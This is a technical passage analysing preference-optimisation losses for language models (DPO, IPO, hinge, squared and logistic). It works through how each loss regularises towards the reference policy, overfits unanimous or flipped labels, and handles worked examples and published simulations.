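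The ratio k = f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures how strongly the quadratic term pulls z towards zero relative to how strongly the linear term pushes it up. Completing the square turns the expansion into a constant multiple of E[(kz − 1)²] plus another constant, which is the IPO loss with kβ in place of β. For DPO's logistic loss, f′(0) = −1/2 and f″(0) = 1/4, so k = 1/2. For IPO's squared loss, f′(0) = −2 and f″(0) = 2, so k = 1. DPO with β = 0.1 therefore starts out like IPO with β = 0.05, and DPO needs twice the β of IPO for the same initial regularisation.

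For the Canberra pair, the approximation is accurate at a small margin but not at a larger one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5, and the logistic loss and the expansion both give 0.474. With β = 0.5, the same policy has a margin of 2.5. The logistic loss is then 0.08 and still falling, while the expansion gives 0.22 and is rising because it has passed its minimum at z = 2.

Pairs with conflicting labels also test the expansion. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, the expansion predicts a best margin of (2p − 1)/k for that pair alone. The exact best margin is the z that minimises p · f(z) + (1 − p) · f(−z).

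| Loss | k | Best z at 70%, expansion | Best z at 70%, exact | Best z at 95%, expansion | Best z at 95%, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 2.94 |
| Savage | 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.80 | 2.94 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truncated quadratic | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | 0 | None | 1 | None | 1 |

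For disputed pairs, all the losses except the hinge behave much like IPO with a suitable β. They diverge when annotators mostly agree.

The expansion fails for the hinge because the hinge is exactly the straight line 1 − z near zero. Its second derivative there is zero, so k = 0, and the expansion would have no regularisation and no minimum. The kink at z = 1 limits the policy, but it does not affect the derivatives at zero. In the exact column, the hinge's best margin is 1 whether 70% or 95% of annotators agree, so it separates a near-tie as widely as an obvious pair. The logistic and squared losses keep near-ties close together.

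Curvature at zero also doesn't fully predict how strongly the smooth losses regularise. The exponential loss has the same k as the squared loss, but in Tang and colleagues' β sweep it regularised about as weakly as the logistic loss. The slope at large z, which differs between the exponential and squared losses, evidently matters too.

### A penalty on the dataset is not a KL penalty

The squared term in the expansion is an average over pairs drawn from μ, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over responses from the policy in training. Tang and colleagues show how closely the two are related. With a(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] as before, the gradient of the KL divergence is

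E[a(y) · ∇log π(y)], with y drawn from π.

The gradient of ½h² for a pair (y, y′) is (a(y) − a(y′)) · (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)). If both responses are drawn independently from π, the products that mix y and y′ are zero on average, because ∇log π has mean zero under π. The two remaining terms add up to twice the KL gradient. The published derivation has a stray factor of ½ and concludes that the gradients are equal, but their direction is the same either way. A KL penalty therefore acts like the squared penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, whereas offline training applies the squared penalty to old samples from μ.

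When μ differs from π, reducing the squared penalty need not reduce the KL divergence. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which the reference policy is a mixture of three narrow Gaussians, centred at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 with weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. The policy is the same mixture shifted by c, its only parameter. The data come from another mixture of three Gaussians with randomly chosen centres. Both the squared penalty and the KL divergence are zero at c = 0, but the penalty also has local minima far from zero, so gradient descent can stop at one of them while the KL divergence is still large.

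A simpler choice of data shows how this happens. Suppose all the samples come from narrow regions around 0 and 0.8, half from each, and the policy has shifted by c = 0.8, so its three peaks are now at 0, 0.8 and 1.6. At the first two, its density is close to that of the reference, and the average squared penalty is only about 0.08. But 30% of the policy's probability is at 1.6, where the reference has almost none, and the KL divergence is about 9.6. No sample comes from near 1.6, so this mismatch does not affect the penalty. A small change in c in either direction raises the penalty, so gradient descent on it would not bring c back to zero.

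The difficulty is less severe than the example suggests, because preference training begins at the reference policy, where both quantities are zero. In a summarisation experiment, Tang and colleagues found that the two quantities rose together near the reference policy but were no longer closely related when β was small.

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, reach a similar conclusion about DPO by a different route. They change the RLHF objective so that its penalty sums only over the responses in the dataset, then repeat the DPO derivation and get exactly the DPO loss. The same loss is therefore compatible with two objectives that have different optima. The restricted penalty isn't a true divergence, since it becomes negative when the policy makes the dataset's responses less likely. At the optimum of the changed objective, a response in the dataset, whether preferred or rejected,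 loses at least 63% of its reference probability unless its reward is higher than that of every response outside the dataset. Asadi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why DPO often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

This explanation is suggestive but not a proof, because the DPO loss does not determine which of the two optima training approaches. Regularisation through the dataset also worked to some extent in the paper's own test. When a model with 7 billion parameters was trained at several values of β, a larger β gave a smaller KL divergence on the trained model's own responses.

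### Newer theory on the choice of f

Since 2025, several papers have used classification theory to study what a good f needs. One basic requirement is calibration, which means that minimising the average loss leads to the same decisions as minimising the error rate. For convex losses, the condition is that the derivative at zero exists and is negative, a 2006 result of Bartlett and colleagues cited in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025). All five convex losses in the table meet this condition, including the hinge, whose kink is at z = 1.

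*RePO* (2025) argues for a different criterion, the convex envelope of the 0-1 loss, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds that loss. It recommends max(0, −x) over an earlier method's logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−x)), because max(0, −x) is this envelope and the logistic loss is not. This gives max(0, −x) only limited support, because the claim is true on an interval that starts at −1, but over the whole real line the envelope is zero everywhere. Also, if x is the score difference itself, max(0, −x) has its kink at zero and is not calibrated. Whenever annotators disagree about a pair, the average loss is smallest at x = 0, whichever side has the majority. Subtracting a positive target from the score difference solves this, but it turns the function back into a hinge with a margin.

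Statisticians call a loss proper if minimising it recovers the preference probability, a stricter requirement than calibration, which concerns only the majority's choice. *DPO Unchained* (2025) divides DPO into three parts: the formula that links reward and policy, a model that turns rewards into choice probabilities, and a loss for estimating those probabilities. It generalises the last two and concludes that the loss need not be convex. The non-convex Savage loss, for example, has the same best prediction as the logistic loss for every pair. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, derive another family that contains DPO by matching ratios of probabilities. All its members have the same optimal policy, so in theory the choice among them affects only the course of training, not the final policy.

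The squared loss of IPO fits less easily into this scheme. Asadi and colleagues present it as classification with soft labels, in which the preferred response has a target probability of σ(1/2) ≈ 62%. That figure assumes β = τ. With β = 2τ, the same loss has a target of σ(1) ≈ 73%, so the target is not an estimate of how many people agree.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the logistic loss to bound a policy's contextual preference accuracy. This is the share of judgements in which the policy favours the chosen response over the other more strongly than the reference policy does. They show that it falls short of the best possible accuracy by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An average loss within 0.01 of the minimum therefore guarantees an accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the best.

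Their main result concerns errors that a larger model can't remove. In DPO, the predicted log-odds for a pair are a difference of two scores, so going round any three responses, they must satisfy

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) + log-odds(C over A) = 0.

Wills and colleagues call the left-hand side, computed from the true preferences, the curl. It is zero for all triples exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds. In the example from the IPO section, 55% prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. The three terms are 0.20, 2.94 and −0.20, so the curl is 2.94, even though the majorities order the responses consistently. By their theorem, the unavoidable excess loss is at most 0.08, and the accuracy bound allows a shortfall of up to 40 percentage points. The actual shortfall is about 2 points, because DPO gets only the order of A and B wrong, and annotators are almost evenly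 split on that pair. The bound is valid but far too loose to predict performance here.

The same test applies to other losses if the best unrestricted prediction replaces the log-odds, and it shows how f and the model of preferences depend on each other. For the squared loss, that prediction is 2p − 1. Suppose three responses have Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. The log-odds are 1, 1 and −2, which sum to zero, so the logistic loss can fit every pair exactly. The values of 2p − 1 are 0.46, 0.46 and −0.76, which sum to 0.16, so the squared loss cannot. The best prediction is half the log-odds for the exponential loss and the log-odds for the Savage loss, so both can also fit every pair. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this favours the logistic loss and others whose best prediction is a multiple of the log-odds.

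A different advantage of the squared loss is that, for any preferences, its optimum has the explicit formula derived in the IPO section. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is unique in their setting, but in general they can describe it only through an implicit equation.

These guarantees are weaker for recovering the scores than for recovering only the decisions. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* combines worst-case bounds to show that an excess loss of ε leads to an error in the scores of at most order ε^(1/4), so reducing the error tenfold could require an excess loss 10,000 times smaller. Less noisy preferences can improve this rate. The analysis by Wills and colleagues requires every preference probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1, which keeps the log-odds finite.

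## Does DPO overfit when preferences look certain?

When each pair has only one label, every preference in the dataset looks certain. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO overfits such data by following the recorded labels and ignoring the reference policy, whatever the value of β. They are right about the limit that training on the loss approaches, but their argument applies less well to real training runs, which stop early and use one set of weights for all prompts. IPO's remedy also has limits.

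### A loss without a minimum

Suppose a share p of annotators prefers response y to response y′. The average logistic loss for this pair is smallest at z = log(p/(1 − p)), so the log-ratio gap settles at

h = log(p/(1 − p))/β.

With β = 0.5, the gap is 2.8 at p = 0.8, 9.2 at p = 0.99 and 18.4 at p = 0.9999. Doubling β halves the gap at each p, as a regularisation strength should. At p = 1, the loss reduces to log(1 + exp(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows and so has no finite minimiser. Training then drives π(y′)/π(y) towards zero for every β, and if y and y′ are the only responses, all the probability ends up on y. Azar and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of reward. A Bradley-Terry model produces certainty only if the difference in reward is infinite, and an infinite reward outweighs any finite KL penalty.

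Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though few real preferences are. If p = 0.8 and three annotators label the pair, all three agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). The table shows the minimiser of each loss for every possible sample. It uses β = 0.4 for DPO and τ = 0.1 for IPO because these values make the two losses regularise equally near the reference policy.

| Votes for the better response | Chance | Gap h under DPO | Gap h under IPO |
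|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | Infinite | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 38.4% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 of 3 | 9.6% | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.8% | Minus infinity | −5 |
| True share of 80% | | 3.5 | 3 |

The two losses give almost the same gap for split votes and for the true share. They differ on unanimous votes, which are the most common outcome here. IPO also overshoots on these, with a gap of 5 instead of the 3 it gives for the true share, but its error is bounded. Its errors also cancel across samples because the IPO gap is a linear function of the observed share. The four IPO gaps, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 3, while the DPO gaps have no finite average.

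Unanimous votes cause problems even when calculating the ideal DPO policy. For a dataset with several raters per pair, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* had to replace the preference share of 1 with a slightly smaller number wherever all the raters agreed.

### Why ordinary RLHF may escape

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so unanimous labels make the optimal reward difference infinite there too. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids the problem because reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularise them, and training ends while the rewards are still finite. If the reward model stops at a difference of 3, the policy stage produces a gap of 3 with a KL coefficient of 1 and a gap of 1 with a coefficient of 3, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it trains no separate reward model.

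Azar and colleagues did not test this explanation with an experiment. They support it with earlier work on RLHF, which found that regularising the reward model was important. The algebra shows that DPO can have the same protection. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy when β equals λ, the KL coefficient of RLHF. A DPO run that stops at z = 3 has an implicit reward difference of 3, and with β = 1 its gap matches that of RLHF with λ = 1. RLHF adds a second control, because developers can choose λ after seeing how large the rewards became, whereas β in DPO is fixed when training begins.

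### What IPO does with two responses

Let y always beat y′, and let both the reference policy and μ, the source of the responses, give each a probability of one half. Against a random response from μ, y wins three quarters of the time, since half of its opponents are copies of itself and it beats those half the time. For y′ the figure is one quarter. IPO's optimal gap is the difference divided by τ, or 1/(2τ), so

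π(y) = σ(1/(2τ)).

This is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.99 at τ = 0.1. DPO's limit is 1 in all three cases.

The labels alone are not enough to determine whether 0.62 is a better answer than 1. If all annotators really would choose y, IPO with τ = 1 leaves 38% of the probability on a response that nobody wants, but if the labels agree by luck, the lower probability is justified. Neither IPO nor DPO can distinguish these cases, but with IPO the developer can use τ to set how much to trust a unanimous sample.

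### Three responses worked in full

With three responses, the hinge loss behaves differently from the other two. Suppose the data contain three comparisons: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. The reference policy is uniform and β = 1, which for IPO means τ = 0.5. Each response has one free score, starting at zero, and the policy is the softmax of the scores, so each margin is the difference between two scores.

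| Loss | π(a) | π(b) | π(c) | Gap a–b | Gap b–c | Gap a–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Hinge, from the reference | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic, in the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The squared loss has a target of 1 for every gap. No policy can meet all three targets, because the gap between a and c is the sum of the other two. The unique policy that minimises the total squared error has scores of 2/3, 0 and −2/3.

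Under the hinge loss, every pair starts below its margin of 1 and pushes its winner's score up and its loser's score down at the same rate. Response a has two wins and rises, c has two losses and falls, and b has one of each and doesn't move. The pair of a and c reaches its margin first, when the scores of a, b and c are 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and stops contributing to the gradient. The other two pairs keep moving a up and c down, at half the speed, until the scores are 1, 0 and −1. The loss is then zero and training stops.

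The hinge loss is also zero for any other policy that scores a at least 1 above b and b at least 1 above c. Scores of 5, 0 and −5 qualify, and they give a 99.3% of the probability. Gradient descent with small steps finds the zero-loss policy with the smallest KL divergence from the reference, but only because it starts at the reference and stops as soon as the loss reaches zero. A single step with a learning rate of 1.5 on the summed loss takes the scores from zero to 3, 0 and −3. That puts 95% on a, and the hinge loss has no gradient there to bring the policy back, whereas the squared loss would return it to 56%. The squared loss itself therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference, while under the hinge loss that limit depends on where training starts and how it proceeds.

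Once the scores order every pair correctly, multiplying them all by a number above 1 lowers the logistic loss on every pair, so no finite scores minimize the loss. But training can approach the limit extremely slowly, and β strongly affects how fast it does. The next table shows the probability of a under plain gradient descent on the summed logistic loss, with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Steps | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
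|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |

With β = 10, reaching 99% would take around 10²⁰ steps. All three columns have the same limit, but no practical run would get close to it in the last column. "For every β" applies to infinite training, and the result of a fixed-length run still depends on β.

DPO and IPO also differ less when regularisation is weak. At β = 0.1, a common setting for language models, IPO's squared loss puts 99.9% of the probability on a in this example, so both methods pick a almost every time.

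### The published simulations

Azar and colleagues trained a policy on this three-response dataset with one free score per response, using 18,000 steps of the Adam optimiser and ten random seeds. DPO converged to the deterministic policy at every τ they tried (τ replaces β in their version of DPO), while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so as the gradient vanishes, its steps shrink much more slowly than those of plain gradient descent, and it gets closer to the limit in the same number of steps.

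The IPO paper also mentions, but does not focus on, a second possible outcome of three comparisons, a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Every label is as certain as before, yet the logistic loss has a finite minimum, at the reference policy, so certainty in the labels is not enough to make DPO diverge. The loss has no finite minimum exactly when the responses to a prompt can be split into two groups such that one group won every comparison between them. Preference data with one pair per prompt always meet this condition, since the preferred response won the only comparison.

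Azar and colleagues also simulate a response that never wins, using a dataset called D3. They report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every τ, while under IPO the probability falls gradually as τ decreases. The dataset as printed, which is the same in the preprint and the conference version, cannot produce these results. It consists of a beating b and b beating a, so response c is in no pair. The score of c has no gradient under either loss, and the two labels on a and b cancel, so a policy that starts uniform stays uniform.

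The text around D3 describes a dataset in which one response never wins and a and c are not compared, so D3 may be missing a third pair in which b beats c. Adding that pair gives the reported pattern. With the logistic loss, the probabilities of a, b and c tend to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With the squared loss, c has a probability of 0.16 at β = 1 and 0.31 at β = 10. The added pair is a guess, but the result supports the general claim about responses that only lose.

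The conference version adds a case in which the preferences among four responses are not transitive. The first four columns of the table give the probability that the response in the row beats the response in the column. The remaining columns follow from those probabilities, assuming a uniform reference policy, uniform sampling and τ = 0.1.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average | IPO optimum | DPO optimum |
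|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 99% | 25% | 25% | 49.75% | 12% | Under 0.1% |
| y₂ | 1% | 50% | 75% | 25% | 37.75% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| y₃ | 75% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 43.75% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| y₄ | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 68.75% | 78% | Over 99.9% |

The first three responses form a cycle, and y₄ beats all of them. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO chose y₄ but DPO chose y₁, and they attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win over y₂. The exact optimum does not support this explanation, because DPO also ranks y₄ first there. Its fitted rewards reproduce each response's average win probability, so it ranks the four responses in the same order as IPO. Even the ΨPO objective with log-odds, which gives a 99% win far more weight, favours y₄ over y₁ (an average of 0.82 against 0.60).

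They also report that DPO failed to stay close to the reference policy as τ grew. At the exact optimum, the share of y₄ under DPO falls from almost 100% at τ = 0.1 to about 50% at τ = 1 and 27% at τ = 10, so τ controls the distance when no preference is certain. The reported failure must therefore come from the sampled labels or the training, and the paper does not give the number of labels for this case. It may be another case where a small sample made preferences look certain, but it is not evidence about how DPO treats cycles.

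The largest simulation has 1,000 responses and annotators who are indifferent between all of them, so the ideal policy is the uniform reference. From 1,000 random comparisons, DPO learned a policy that concentrated on a few responses and gave many others almost zero probability, and raising τ made little difference. IPO also failed at low τ but came close to uniform at high τ. Each response appears in only two comparisons on average, so by chance about 23% of responses have only wins and another 23% only losses. In a smaller version with 100 responses and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the uniform policy as the data grew, and IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons as DPO.

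This design shows how DPO turns noise into confident preferences. It also favours whichever method moves least from the reference policy, because that policy is already ideal and a method that learned nothing would get a perfect score. None of these simulations tests how much useful signal IPO loses by staying closer to the reference policy.

### Early stopping and shared weights

Azar and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can reduce the overfitting, and language model training does end far from the point where the policy gives rejected responses no probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for five epochs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The validation loss fell to a minimum and then rose, the usual sign of overfitting. At the minimum, where early stopping would end the run, DPO had corrected fewer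 than 10% of the training pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly.

However, validation loss may be a poor signal for when to stop training. In another run of the same model, the share of correctly ranked pairs and the win rate against a baseline rose together at first. Later, the ranking kept improving while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still decreasing. The paper suggests that widening the margin too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. This kind of over-optimisation differs from fitting noise in the labels, which would raise the held-out loss.

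Shared weights also change the argument, because a network does not set each response's score independently. Suppose 100 prompts are so alike that the network gives their pairs the same margin, and the concise answer is preferred in 80 pairs and the long one in 20. Each pair has only one label, so its preference looks certain, but the best common margin is log 4 ≈ 1.39, as it would be for one pair with 100 annotators. A network that can memorise each pair is not limited to this margin. How far DPO overfits therefore depends not only on the loss function but also on whether the model is still learning general patterns or has begun to memorise.

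### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

As the IPO section showed, a policy can meet IPO's fixed target and still rank a pair wrongly if the rejected response's lead under the reference policy, c, exceeds 1/(2τ). *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* derives this from a similar result for DPO, that a policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most log(1 + exp(−βc)).

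For the Canberra pair, c = 9. To put the pair in the right order, DPO has to reduce its loss from 0.69 at the start of training to below 0.34 if β = 0.1, or below 0.011 if β = 0.5. It can do either because its gap has no upper limit. For IPO with τ = 0.05, the target gap is 10, so a loss (h − 1/(2τ))² below (10 − 9)² = 1 on the pair guarantees the right order. The unlimited push that Azar and colleagues object to therefore also lets DPO correct any pair, given enough training.

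The KL penalty can make a wrong ranking optimal, so a wrong ranking is not always a failure. If 80% of annotators prefer the Canberra answer, the ideal gap under RLHF and DPO is 13.9 with β = 0.1, which is large enough to reverse the order, and 2.8 with β = 0.5, which is not. With β = 0.5, staying close to the reference policy counts for more in the objective than ranking this pair correctly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion. They claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if, for every pair,

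log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l) > −Δr/β,

where Δr is the true difference in reward. Where this fails, they warn of an "undesirable solution space" of policies that have moved towards the preferred response but still favour the rejected one. The partly trained policy in the report's first example is in this space, with Canberra still 4 behind Sydney after starting 9 behind.

The inequality correctly identifies when the RLHF optimum ranks a pair as people do, but the equivalence does not depend on it. Let Δr = 2, so that 88% of annotators prefer Canberra, and let β = 0.5. The condition fails, since −9 is below −4. The RLHF optimum has a gap of Δr/β = 4, which leaves Canberra 5 behind. The average DPO loss over these annotators is smallest at z = 2, which is also a gap of 4, so both methods have the same optimum and keep the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry model constrains the difference in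 reward, and nothing in the derivation of DPO requires the policy to favour the preferred response outright. The earlier equivalence proofs by Azar and colleagues and in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* do not need the condition, although the first assumes that a finite best fit exists.

Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO keeps increasing its advantage over the reference policy where RLHF would stop. This is true when the labels are unanimous, but it then happens because the loss has no minimum, regardless of how the reference policy ranks the pair. If the increase never stopped, the policy would eventually leave the undesirable space.

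Their point about weak gradients is stronger. The DPO gradient weights each pair by σ(−z), which starts at 1/2 however wrong the reference policy is. By the time the policy gives Canberra and Sydney equal probability, the weight is 0.29 if β = 0.1 but only 0.011 if β = 0.5. Training can therefore stall before the order of the two answers changes when β times the reference policy's error is large.

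Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a positive amount from z inside the logistic loss, with a larger amount when the reference policy assigns low probability to the two responses. This keeps the gradient large for longer. The loss still has no minimum, because a shifted logistic curve also keeps falling as z grows, so CPO still has the problem with unanimous labels.

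### When both responses become less likely

In the two-response example, any probability the rejected response loses goes to the preferred one. In a language model, it can go to many other responses instead. The reference policy gives the Sydney answer a probability of exp(−15), about 3 in 10 million, so removing that exact text would hardly change what the model writes. An unlimited gap is dangerous because of its side effects on other responses, including the preferred one.

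DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. According to Yang and colleagues, Fisch and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO's implicit rewards tend towards infinity, often while the policy gives even preferred responses almost no probability. *3D-Properties* (2025) reports that the likelihood of rejected responses drops drastically and that learning degrades into suppressing responses.

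This cannot happen on a single pair if every response has its own score. A gradient step then raises the preferred response's score by δ and lowers the rejected one's by δ, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes by δ · (1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)), which is always positive. That guarantee no longer holds when the scores depend on shared weights. The Canberra and Sydney answers share much of their wording, so an update that makes one less likely can also make the other less likely.

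Suppose the network can change the two answers' probabilities only through one parameter, and raising it by one unit lowers the Canberra answer's log-probability by 1 and the Sydney answer's by 3. The gap grows by 2 per unit, so raising the parameter initially lowers all three losses. With IPO at τ = 0.1, training stops at a gap of 5, after 2.5 units, when the Canberra answer is about 12 times less likely than before. With the normalised hinge loss, it stops at a gap of 1/β. The logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training has no stopping point, and the probabilities of both the preferred Canberra answer and the rejected Sydney answer tend to zero.

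Limiting the gap helps in this example, but it does not limit the fall in log-probability in general. If each unit lowers the log-probability of the Canberra answer by 9 and that of the other answer by 10, the gap grows by only 1 per unit. IPO then reaches its target gap of 5 after the Canberra answer has lost 45 in log-probability, which makes it practically impossible to generate. Controlling the gap regularises the ratio between two responses in the data towards the reference policy, but not the probability of either response. Azar and colleagues' claim that IPO always regularises towards the reference policy therefore holds only for that ratio.

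## What flipped labels do to each loss, and how to correct for them

A flipped label pushes the policy towards the worse response. The harm depends on whether correct labels for the same pair or similar pairs outweigh it. If annotators label each pair many times, the correct labels can outweigh the flipped one, but a pair whose only label is flipped has no correct label of its own to offset the error.

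### Many labels for each pair

Suppose y_w is certainly the better response, but each annotator records the opposite with probability ε, below 1/2. With many labels, the average loss at margin z is

(1 − ε) · f(z) + ε · f(−z).

This is the average for a pair on which a share 1 − ε of annotators agree, so the best margins are the ones given earlier for split votes, log((1 − ε)/ε) for the logistic loss and 1 − 2ε for the squared loss. For z between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss is 1 − (1 − 2ε)z, which falls as z increases. Above z = 1, it is ε(1 + z), which rises. The best margin for the hinge loss is therefore 1 for any ε between 0 and 1/2.

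| Flip rate ε | Logistic (DPO) | Squared (IPO) | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 1 | Any z ≥ 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.41 | 0.2 | 1 |

All three losses still favour the right response. Flips even give the logistic loss the finite minimum it lacks on unanimous labels.

When careful annotators disagree and a share p of them would choose y_w, flipping labels at rate ε changes the recorded share to (1 − 2ε)p + ε. The margin that minimizes the squared loss then falls from 2p − 1 to (1 − 2ε)(2p − 1), so a flip rate of 20% leaves every pair with 60% of its clean margin. Under the logistic loss, flips shrink the margins of confident pairs much more than those of close ones. At the same flip rate, the best margin falls from 0.20 to 0.12 when p = 0.55, but from 4.60 to 1.35 when p = 0.99.

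Because of this uneven shrinkage, the flipped preferences no longer fit a Bradley-Terry model. Take three responses with Bradley-Terry scores of 2, 1 and 0. After 20% of labels are flipped, the log-odds are 0.57 between neighbours and 0.99 between the first and last. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds between the first and last would have to be 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, so DPO cannot fit every pair exactly. It still orders the responses correctly if it can set each response's score independently, because its ranking follows the responses' average win probabilities, and uniform flips do not change the order of those averages.

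For IPO, uniform flips act exactly like stronger regularisation. Fix the order of the two responses, and let s be +1 if the first is truly better and −1 if the second is. With h as the log-ratio gap in that order, the IPO loss is

(h − s/(2τ))² = h² − sh/τ + 1/(4τ²).

A flip reverses s, so the recorded label averages (1 − 2ε)s and the average loss is h² − (1 − 2ε)sh/τ plus a constant. Up to a constant, this equals the loss on clean labels with τ replaced by τ/(1 − 2ε). With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the effective τ is 0.167 and the target gap falls from 5 to 3. A developer who knew the flip rate could cancel the effect by lowering τ. The identity holds at every h, so it applies to any model, including a network with shared weights. It requires the same flip rate on every pair, and it describes averages, so the effect of the flips in a small dataset can still differ from what it predicts.

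DPO has a similar property for near-tie noise, which Im and Li model with a temperature ω. In their model, the log-odds are Δr/ω for every pair, so the optimal gap is Δr/(ωβ), the same as with Bradley-Terry labels and ωβ in place of β. A squared loss would shrink the gaps unevenly across these pairs.

### One label for each pair

When each pair has only one label, a flipped label looks like a certain preference for the worse response. The three-response example from the section on overfitting had a uniform reference policy, β = 1, and the labels a over b, b over c, and a over c. If the first label flips, the labels still form a consistent ranking, with b first, a second, and c third, so nothing in them reveals the error. Every loss then gives its earlier solution with a and b exchanged.

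| Loss | π(a) before the flip | π(a) after | π(b) after | π(c) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Hinge, from the reference | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Logistic, in the limit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

IPO also learns the wrong order, but it leaves a with 29% of the probability, while DPO eventually leaves it with none. The other two possible flips do less damage to a. Reversing b over c only swaps b and c. Reversing a over c creates a cycle, and training that starts from the reference policy then leaves the policy unchanged under all three losses.

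Repeated labels change the comparison. If annotators label all three comparisons many times, a stays ahead, but the losses lose different amounts of signal:

| Flip rate | π(a), squared | π(a), hinge | π(a), logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The hinge figure at a 40% flip rate depends on starting from the reference policy, because the minimum is no longer unique. Above a flip rate of one third, raising both neighbouring margins to 1 would raise the margin between a and c to 2, and the flipped labels would add more loss than the extra separation removes. The loss then fixes only the margin between a and c, so a policy that gives a and b equal probability has the same average loss as the one in the table. The rule that the hinge's best margin is 1 at any flip rate applies only to a pair on its own.

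When each prompt has a single pair and the network can memorise all of them, it learns a fraction ε of the pairs in the wrong direction under every loss. The loss determines only how far the margin moves in that direction. Measured relative to the true preference, the margin on these pairs goes to −1 under IPO, and also under the hinge loss if the steps are small, but it falls without limit under DPO.

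### How strongly each label pulls

During training, a label's influence depends on the slope of f at the current margin. At a margin of −3, the policy strongly contradicts the label, and at 3 it already follows the label closely.

| Margin z | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1 | 8 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 4, in the opposite direction |

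Part of the difference is only scale, which changing the learning rate would remove. Compared with its slope at the start of training, the logistic loss is 1.9 times as steep for a label at z = −3, the hinge is equally steep, and the squared loss is four times as steep. As z falls further, the logistic ratio stays below 2, while the squared ratio grows without limit.

IPO therefore limits how far any label can push the policy, but it gives the most weight to the labels that the policy contradicts most confidently. If the policy has learned the right answer from other data, those labels are the most likely to be wrong. Least-squares regression is sensitive to outliers in the same way. In practice, IPO's target keeps most margins near 1, so a flipped label's margin will more often be near −1, where its gradient is twice as large as at the start of training, than near −3.

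The extra weight matters less when correct and flipped labels share one margin. In the earlier example of 100 similar prompts whose pairs share a margin, if the 20 dissenting labels are flips, the total slopes from correct and flipped labels cancel at z = 0.6 under IPO. There, each correct label has a slope of 0.8 in size and each flipped label 3.2. Under DPO, they cancel at z = 1.39, where the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Under any smooth loss, a flipped label's slope at the point where they cancel must be (1 − ε)/ε times as large as a correct label's, which is four times here. The losses differ more when a flipped label affects other pairs through shared model parameters.

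### Losses that flips only rescale

Rearranging the average loss under flips isolates their effect:

(1 − ε) · f(z) + ε · f(−z) = (1 − 2ε) · f(z) + ε · [f(z) + f(−z)].

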